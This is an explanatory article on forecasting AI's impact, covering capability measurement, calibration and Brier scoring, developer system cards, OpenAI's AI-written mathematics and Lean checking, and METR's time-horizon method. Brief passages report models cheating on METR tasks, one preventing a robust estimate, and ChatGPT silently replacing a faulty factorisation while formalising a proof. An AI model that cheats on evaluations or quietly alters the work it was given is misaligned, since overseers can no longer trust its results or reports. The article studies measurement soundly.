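# Forecasting AI's impact when capabilities are hard to measure or verify

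## What is being forecast and why the starting point is disputed

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and how they will change work, security and science. Most current forecasts concern general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn patterns from large collections of text, images and code and can do many kinds of task. Forecasters draw on surveys of researchers, prediction markets, trends in computing power and written scenarios. Governments use the forecasts to plan laws and defences, and companies use them to plan hiring and investment.

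Every such forecast has to start from what AI systems can do now. People dispute this, though for most subjects the present is the easy part. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, point out that views differ widely even about things anyone could observe today, such as how fast AI is spreading. They argue that until measurement of the present improves, much of the effort put into prediction is misdirected, because nobody will be able to settle who was right.

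### From capability to effect

A system's capability is what it can do with suitable tools, instructions and computing power. Capability alone has little effect on output, employment or the pace of research. Someone first has to build the system into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations usually have to rearrange their work around it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), divides this chain into three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then it reaches widely used products. Later, it begins to shift productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. Much apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different stages. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose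 term for systems that match people across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

How long the gaps last is also an open question. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the number of users is a weak guide to a technology's effect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares the headline figure that 40% of American adults use generative AI with the less quoted figure that the tools account for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on firms' use of ChatGPT, likewise treats adoption as the beginning of deployment. Firms with the same tool differ greatly in how many of their staff use it, how heavily,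 and for what.

The economic model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts the link between capability and adoption into one line:

effective automation = d(t) × s(t)

Here s(t) is the share of tasks that AI could technically perform at time t, and d(t) is the fraction of those tasks that firms have actually automated, which rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI can do 40% of tasks and that firms have automated a quarter of these, which puts effective automation at 10%. If AI can really do only 20% of tasks, effective automation is 5%. Every estimate of wages or employment that builds on the 10% then starts from a figure double the true one, and better data on adoption will not correct the error.

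A bad estimate of capability affects some forecasts more than others. While adoption is low, doubling s(t) moves the economic total by only a point or two, so a forecast of next year's employment can still be accurate when the capability estimate is wrong. Low adoption does not limit the error in security forecasts in the same way. As Sarma and colleagues note, a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely, since one group with access may be enough.

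Any forecast of impact therefore involves three uncertainties: what a system can do now, how fast that changes, and what follows from it. An example from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, shows how much the first can matter on its own. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates the length of software task a system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee puts the doubling time at six or seven months. At that rate, systems would take another ten to twelve months to reach a 40-hour task, a full working week, if the starting point is 12 hours, and 18 to 21 months if it is 5 hours. If it is 66 hours, a week-long task was already within reach in February.

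The rate of progress is also hard to measure, because forecasters calculate it from successive estimates of current capabilities, and noise in the latest estimate can look like acceleration. Lee leaves open whether the jump in early 2026 was real. Skill at predicting the technology does not guarantee skill at predicting its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and who in 2021 made predictions about AI over the next five years. They say his technical predictions were eerily accurate, but his predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong.

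### Why capability is hard to read

A test can understate what an AI system is able to do if the system is given poor instructions, too few tools or too little computation. Elicitation is the work of improving these conditions so that the system shows its full capability, and it can raise scores greatly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a software-repair benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) when researchers ran it with simple supporting software. The best public set-up for the same model reached 62.2%.

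Both numbers are imperfect measures of ability. The simple set-up left ability unused, but the best ones often contain prompts written for that benchmark, which may help less on other code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target for testing at what a motivated bad actor could draw out of a model, but notes that some further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much effort is enough. A low score may therefore reflect either a weak system or too little effort in testing it.

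Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Even a perfect measure of an AI system would not be enough to determine uplift, which also depends on who the users are and what help they already had. A navigation app may save a visitor an hour in a strange city but save a local taxi driver no time. Similarly, one model can give large uplift to beginners and none to experts. Some of the most serious security questions are about uplift. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. A model's ability to answer expert questions about pathogens does not settle whether it would give a novice that much help, since a novice also needs materials and laboratory skill.

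AI developers also use internal models that they have not released and that outsiders cannot try. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies' internal models are more capable than anything the public can use. A forecast that starts from public products therefore starts below the current level of capability, and outsiders can only estimate how far below.

Forecasters therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for ones they cannot measure directly. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI systems can pass, although answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. The exam is a fair proxy for human candidates because people who pass it tend to have other abilities that legal work needs, but nobody can assume that an AI system that passes also has those abilities.

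Narayanan also matches a type of evidence to each stage of the chain: benchmarks for the underlying models, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for the wider adjustment. Forecasters go wrong when they treat a result from one stage as if it measured another.

### Probabilities and the rules for scoring them

Careful forecasters state a probability instead of a plain yes or no. A single outcome can hardly refute a probability forecast, since a 70% chance of rain still leaves a 30% chance of a dry day. The test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

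The usual score for a yes/no question is the Brier score,

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. The square also makes honesty the best policy. Someone who really believes in a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

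Scoring forecasts against outcomes works less well for rare events, which are the subject of several of the most important questions about AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year receives a tiny penalty in each quiet year, while one who says zero receives none. If the catastrophe comes in year fifty, the forecaster who said zero will have had the better score for 49 years and will finish only slightly behind, with a total penalty of 1.00 against 0.98.

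Scoring also requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question came out. These are easy to write for rain because meteorologists settled how to measure it long ago. *Measurement of Precipitation*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, defines the amount as the depth of water that would cover level ground. Under the guide, observers should read the gauge at fixed times, to the nearest 0.2 millimetres, and place it at least twice as far from any obstacle as the obstacle's height above the gauge's rim. Wind still carries drops past a raised gauge, so the reference instrument sits in a pit with its rim at ground level. Meteorologists have an agreed procedure with known errors, although according to ISO's *Hydrometry*, an international standard, no absolute physical standard exists for checking a rain gauge.

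Social quantities can also have an agreed measure. Unemployment has one, so two forecasters who bet on next month's rate will agree on who won. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* defines Americans as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and are available to work. People awaiting recall from a temporary layoff count even if they haven't looked. The bureau applies this definition in a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and the definition has changed little since the survey began in 1940. Economists can still argue about whether it captures hardship, and the bureau publishes no official total for underemployment because it found no objective criteria that would work in such a survey.

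AI capability has no comparably reliable measure. Results depend on how hard the tester tries, the best systems may be unavailable for testing, and the tasks may be too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. People writing forecasting questions about AI can leave a concept vague, so that forecasters answer slightly different questions, or narrow it until a judge can rule on it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five rival definitions of human-level AGI. Even "share of work automated" becomes hard to define when a restaurant redesigns its menu to suit the machines, because the old tasks disappear without being automated.

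Narrowing the target also has a drawback. Sarma and colleagues think it probably makes prediction-market dates earlier than survey dates, because a specific target is easier to reach than the broad idea it represents.

### Two opposite suspicions

One suspicion throughout the debate is that developers overstate what their systems do. They sell the systems, raise money on their promise and hold most of the evidence, including internal test results they don't have to publish. Bengio and colleagues find that performance on pre-release tests often seems to exaggerate practical usefulness, because real work is messier than the tests. They do not accuse companies of dishonesty.

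Public evidence may also understate capability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in academic papers with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured the gap on a capability index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About half the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

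The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so either the estimated dates inflate the larger figure or papers that report dates also use newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study on a better model, and some of the reported failures might well persist on one. Their measure also leaves out internal models, and including them would widen the gap.

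Both suspicions can be correct about the same system, which may be less useful in an office than expected and still have a dangerous ability that testing did not reveal. But neither suspicion is evidence about any particular system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that weak testing creates uncertainty but does not prove that a hidden capability exists. Similarly, a developer's commercial motive is a reason to check its figures, but does not show that they are wrong.

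## What developers report about their own systems

Most of what outsiders know about the strongest AI systems comes from the companies that build them. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, in which it outlines how it trained the model and reports test results. The tests include ordinary benchmarks, tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, and tests of behavior, such as whether the model deceives its users. The developer also describes its safeguards and explains why it judged the model fit for release. In a risk report, which is broader, a developer assesses how likely its models are to cause serious harm and argues that its precautions are enough. These reports often cover models that only the developer's own staff use.

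Company staff write both documents. Outside testers sometimes contribute results, but the company decides what to include. A reader with access to the released model can rerun the public benchmarks and try similar prompts. Outsiders need the company's agreement to rerun a biology test whose questions it keeps secret for safety, or to try the model without its safeguards. Any reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the results. For example, if a company reports high scores on every test of dangerous knowledge but calls the model safe because its staff doubt that novices could use the knowledge, its safety case rests on the staff's opinion.

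### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Developers have commercial reasons to report impressive results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) connects OpenAI's mathematical results with its planned stock market listing, which the company reportedly hopes will value it at up to $1.4 trillion. Success in research mathematics supports the idea that its models are close to AGI. Developers also face pressure from rivals. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

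Developers can make false claims in haste, without intending to deceive. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

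Developers also have reasons not to report a dangerous ability, since they may then have to pay for safeguards, delay a product or answer to regulators. A developer also has a motive to withhold a finding if it expects the government to ask it to stop the research. After OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both to suspend that research, according to a New York Times report relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

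Announcing a success can help rivals, because they learn where to look. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten hard mathematical problems, including a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, users soon got two models that were already public, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, to prove the same result.

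Exposed exaggerations are a poor guide to whether developers overstate their systems' abilities more than they understate them. Someone like Bloom can refute a public exaggeration, but outsiders have no claim to refute when a company says nothing about an ability.

### The lag behind internal models

OpenAI credited the ten August results to an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model. By early October outsiders were using Astra. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of new results from another model it had not yet released. Outsiders therefore got access to Astra about two months at most after OpenAI reported its results, but by the time they could measure it, the company already had a stronger model.

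By the time a developer releases a product with its system card, staff have been using the system for some time, so dating a capability by the card will place it too late.

The difference in ability between internal and public models is harder to estimate than the delay, and a developer's announcements can make it look larger than it is. Public models could have produced the non-sofic proof before anyone asked them for it. In thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, one user reports that agents running on public models had already solved some of the October problems. Part of an internal model's apparent lead may come from its developer's effort in posing questions.

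### Claims that carry their own proof

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say which. Mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that around 45% came with some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's own figure, about 42% of the main results.

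Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what the proof has already established, so a reader does not have to trust the author or even understand the argument. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops the language confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

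The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the response to several bugs that became known in August. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command reruns a proof through all of them, so a false theorem would have to get past every one. One of the new kernels has its own machine-checked proof of consistency. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

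The kernel cannot confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in English. Someone has to compare the two and, for AI-written code, run further tests. According to Xena Project, nobody had done this systematically for the OpenAI release by mid-November.

The written argument may also differ from the one the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how with a school-level example. The polynomial

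p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put this argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT silently used the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true and the computer had verified it, yet the proof on the page was still wrong.

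They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code is enough for a forecaster who wants to know what the model can do. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper.

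Manuscripts without Lean code need human readers to check them. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them, one because a sign error had invalidated an argument and the other two because they depended on the first. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Scientific American credited outside experts.

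Of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, three were withdrawn, which is less than 1%. thezvi argues that the real error rate must be low, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake. The number of withdrawals was still three in mid-November, which supports the argument. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and readers who give up on a paper won't find its mistakes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The low count is good evidence about the famous results, which attract readers, but weaker evidence about the rest.

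### What a proof leaves out

A valid proof shows that the system succeeded once, but not how often it failed. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed failures on other major problems but did not say how many.

OpenAI reported in its October release that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include consequences and alternative proofs as well as a main result, so one family may answer several problems. OpenAI also published only what it judged significant, so the model may have solved easier problems that are missing from the count. Both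 would make the true rate higher than 9%. Counting only complete solutions would lower it, because some manuscripts report partial progress.

The rate also depends on how the 4,000 questions were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed problems to itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond to the magazine about this. A model that picks its own questions can pick ones it is likely to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, so that others can see whether it fails on particular subjects or at random. For someone with one specific problem to solve, that information is more useful than the total number of successes.

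The computing time required is similarly unclear. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but that figure excludes failed attempts. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Some results also took much longer than the average. The Navier–Stokes solution took the model about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify.

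Small differences in wording can change the apparent cost of a result by a factor of ten. Willison thought OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of its August results, but in the announcement that thezvi quotes, $2,000 appears to be the total cost of finding all ten.

A proof also doesn't show how much people helped. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The exceptions include work on the Riemann zeta function, where people also edited the text for readability. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had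 asked AI companies to disclose their prompts and computing costs. OpenAI gave averages and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but no prompts and no computing times for individual problems.

Forecasts of impact depend on these omitted details. A system that solves 9% of hard problems unaided for the price of a few hours' computing would change research differently from one that needs experts to choose the questions and discard the failures, even though both could produce the same valid proofs.

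### Claims that only a few outsiders can check

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government adopted to resist future quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery; publishing a proof would help attackers.

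Two people with access to more of the evidence have supported the claim, though neither gave details. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told reporters two days earlier that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use. LBC's *'Do not ignore this'* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was a big deal.

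Such confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or misunderstood their finding. The severity of the weakness is much less certain. A mathematical weakness may make an attack slightly easier but still impractical, or it may make one that criminals can afford. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", but in a joint statement, it and two other US bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". One security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* sees no contradiction, because spies can collect encrypted data today and decrypt it years later.

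The parties' actions may be more informative than their statements. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, a change that would be expensive to make just for show. Britain kept its deadlines of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, and Whitehouse called that timetable sufficient. A reasonable reading is that the weakness is real but officials do not expect it to cause widespread damage within months. However, the agencies are not wholly neutral, since they had been urging organisations to switch long before the discovery.

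Earlier the same week, Anthropic published separate work on the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography. Outside cryptographers read it and judged that it had little practical impact. Nobody can yet publicly judge the withheld findings in the same way.

### Claims that rest on the developer's word

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The full Millennium Prize Problem also requires a proof of a property called the mass gap. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it, so no one else could check it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

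The committee later released Lean code for the proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical post published the next day on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the result is a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. The post adds that nothing had yet appeared to support OpenAI's larger claim about completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, and it accuses the company of using hype to defend its valuation. It objects to OpenAI's description of the theorem but does not dispute the proof. The description was also the problem in the Erdős episode, where GPT-5 had found solutions, but in other people's papers. When outsiders cannot inspect any evidence for a developer's claim, the safest assumption is often that something real happened and that the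 headline overstates it.

The safety conclusions in system cards also rest largely on the developer's word, as do companies' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research. Such claims are more credible when they go against the company's interests. When developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, their admission of doubt cost them money and invited scrutiny, so it deserves more trust than an assurance from the same companies that a model needs no extra protection. Publishing the tests behind such an assurance would help, but it would not settle the matter as quickly as the Lean code narrowed the Yang–Mills claim, because written answers don't show whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

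## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Outsiders can check a public model's benchmark scores themselves, but they still have to work out what a score implies about anything beyond the benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, contains 500 problems that people reported in twelve open-source software projects. An AI system reads the report and the code, then writes a change, which must pass automated tests. A score of 60% means that the system solved 300 of these problems, but doesn't establish that it could solve 60% of the problems in a working programmer's queue. That inference depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam in difficult French has poor construct validity for most pupils, because it also tests their French.

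### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its problems come from public projects, so the original programmers' fixes are also public and can end up in training data. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flaws in the tests had made the benchmark a poor measure of progress among the best systems.

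Keeping the tasks secret only partly solves the problem. Developers train models on large numbers of problems that can be graded automatically, so a model may have practiced a benchmark's kind of task extensively without seeing the benchmark itself. Thomas Kwa, a main contributor to METR's time-horizon research, makes this point in a METR note (2026). He writes that to avoid overstating real performance, a test-maker essentially has to build more realistic practice tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

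A benchmark can also become too easy. When scores approach the highest achievable level, two systems of very different ability can score almost the same. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, leaving about 30 of the 500 problems unsolved, and some of those may be faulty. One commenter in the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and was not sure that 93.9% was possible.

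### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability by the time a human expert needs for a task, which, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks in software and research, and METR enlarged the set to 228 in January 2026. The tasks range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person around 45 minutes.

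METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Like new employees, these people start each task without background knowledge. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours.

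Next, METR gives the model supporting software with tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each remaining task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

METR then fits a curve for the probability p(t) that the model succeeds at a task of length t:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b·ln t)))

The number a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that best match the runs, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

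The horizon comes from solving the equation for t. Success is 50% likely when the expression a − b·ln t is zero, so the 50% horizon is

h50 = exp(a/b)

For 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and a − b·ln t must equal ln 4. The 80% horizon is therefore

h80 = exp((a − ln 4)/b)

Dividing one by the other removes a and leaves h50/h80 = 4^(1/b), so anyone who knows the two published horizons can recover the slope.

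To get error bars, METR repeats the fit many times, each time on a random sample drawn from its tasks and runs. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the set.

### A long horizon with a flat curve

In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, its highest published figure at the time. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below that of an earlier model, according to the METR statement in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The ratio is 10.7, which gives b ≈ 0.58. With that slope, doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. The same curve gives these limits for a user who needs a particular success rate:

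| Success rate needed | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 90% | 7 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%.

The flat curve also shows that length explains only part of what makes a task hard for the model. If Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. A commenter in the same thread noticed that it had solved about half of the tasks between 4 and 16 hours but only a quarter of those between 2 and 4 hours, most of which were in cybersecurity. GPT-5 had a similar pattern. METR found that it always succeeded on about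 a third of the tasks near its own horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A company that needs reliability would therefore do better to find out which kinds of task the model always gets right, since giving it shorter tasks isn't enough. How much reliability the company needs depends on how hard the answers are to check. If a computer can verify the answer, as with a Lean proof, a 50% success rate may be usable because failures are easy to discard. Kwa thinks some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time, especially when errors are serious and hard to spot.

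METR's later figures for Opus 4.5 are less extreme. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, with an interval of 21 to 105 minutes for the latter. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.77. The 50% horizon barely changed, but the 80% horizon, which is the one that matters for reliability, nearly doubled, partly because METR had found a mistake in its method that made every curve too flat.

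### The top of the scale

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. The measure has no upper limit, but to estimate it METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. None exceeds 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is extrapolated beyond any task the model attempted.

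METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. The tasks could still show that a future model was much better than Mythos Preview, but not by how much. On METR's data, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, the gap between 8.5 and 55 hours is almost a year of progress. Cheating can make the problem worse, and METR got no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

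The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged the set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Timing more people would be slow and expensive. According to a reply in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the existing human times took researchers several years of combined work and are still incomplete.

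### How far the analysis moves the number

Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour estimate, shows how much depends on choices that a reader of the chart never sees. A research note for METR repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
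| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model has more successes but a shorter horizon because of how METR fits its curve. METR's formula puts the chance of success on very short tasks near 100%, so a few careless failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve. The flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. METR's earlier mistake, including a term that penalised steep slopes, had a similar effect. Removing that term in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

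One check for contamination is to leave out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set. Most models do about equally well without them, but Opus 4.6's estimate fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On one of these, its success rate was 100%, compared with zero for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The note attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being particularly good at this type of work. If so, the drop doesn't reflect contamination, but a few tasks still account for nearly five hours of the estimate.

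The correction for human times is the least certain. The note finds that when METR relies on an estimate of a task's length, the true length is usually within a factor of four of it. Many of the longest tasks probably look longer than they are, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The effect could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, has the opposite effect. A person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task is not quick. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Every estimate in the table falls within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, though the last one barely does, so the interval summarizes the evidence better than the 12-hour figure.

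The doubling time is more robust, because errors that affect all models alike cancel out. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. With the 228-task set, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 21 months if it doubled every 165 days, and in about 16 months if it doubled every 131.

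Forecasters also have to decide how much history to use. Extrapolating METR's original trend, which began in 2019 and had a doubling time of about seven months, gives a month-long time horizon in 2030. Extrapolating the trend since 2023 gives one in 2027. The choice of trend affects the forecast more than any of the corrections, and forecasters cannot settle it from the data because nobody knows whether the recent pace will last.

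### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Outsiders were using Astra about eight months after the release of Opus 4.6. At the slower pace that Lee assumed in April, going from 12-hour tasks to week-long ones would have taken ten to twelve months.

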